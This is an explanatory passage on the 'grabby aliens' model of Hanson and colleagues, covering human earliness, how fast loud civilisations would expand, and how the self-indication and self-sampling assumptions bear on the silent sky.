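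The "grabby aliens" model, which Robin Hanson and three colleagues presented in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), uses this effect. Loud, or grabby, civilisations expand fast, visibly change the regions they take and prevent newcomers from arising there, while quiet ones do none of this. The model has three parameters: how often loud civilisations appear, how steeply that rate rises with time, and how fast they expand.

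Humans seem to have arrived early in the history of the universe. If intelligent life has to pass through n very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet has completed them all grows roughly as the nth power of time. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small red stars can shine for trillions of years, so most intelligent life should appear long after now. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by supposing that loud civilisations will eventually fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising, so civilisations like ours have to appear before then.

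"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. We don't see them because their expansion follows closely behind their light. If space were not expanding, a civilisation spreading at half of light speed would have taken 12.5% of the volume from which anyone could see it. At 90% of light speed, it would have taken 73%, and at 99%, about 97%, leaving few places from which an independent observer could see it coming.

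The model depends on the claim that we are early. If planets around small red stars can't support complex life, perhaps because flares strip away their air, most of the later opportunities for it to arise disappear, and the date of our appearance needs no special explanation. Hanson and colleagues infer the expansion speed partly from the absence of visible aliens, so it isn't an independent measurement.

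If the model is right, it counts against the idea that the Galaxy is full of superintelligences that stay home. Hanson and colleagues calculate that even one other quiet civilisation could have existed in our Galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations ever becomes loud. If the fraction is higher, quiet civilisations must be very rare too.

The selection effect also raises a problem for the calculation at the start of this section. Anyone who exists to look will see an empty sky, but the calculation treated that as something that might not have happened. Suppose 100 planets would each produce observers like us if left alone. If every superintelligence stays home, all 100 groups of observers exist and see an empty sky. If some expand and take 90 of the planets first, only ten groups exist, but they also see an empty sky.

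Whether our existence then favours staying home depends on a disputed rule of reasoning, for which Sandberg and colleagues describe two candidates. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were chosen at random from all possible observers. This favours the case with 100 groups like ours over the case with ten, by ten to one. It also favours universes in which civilisations are common, which makes rarity a less likely explanation of the silence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. If we compare ourselves only with observers in our position, they all see an empty sky in both cases, so the silence favours neither case.
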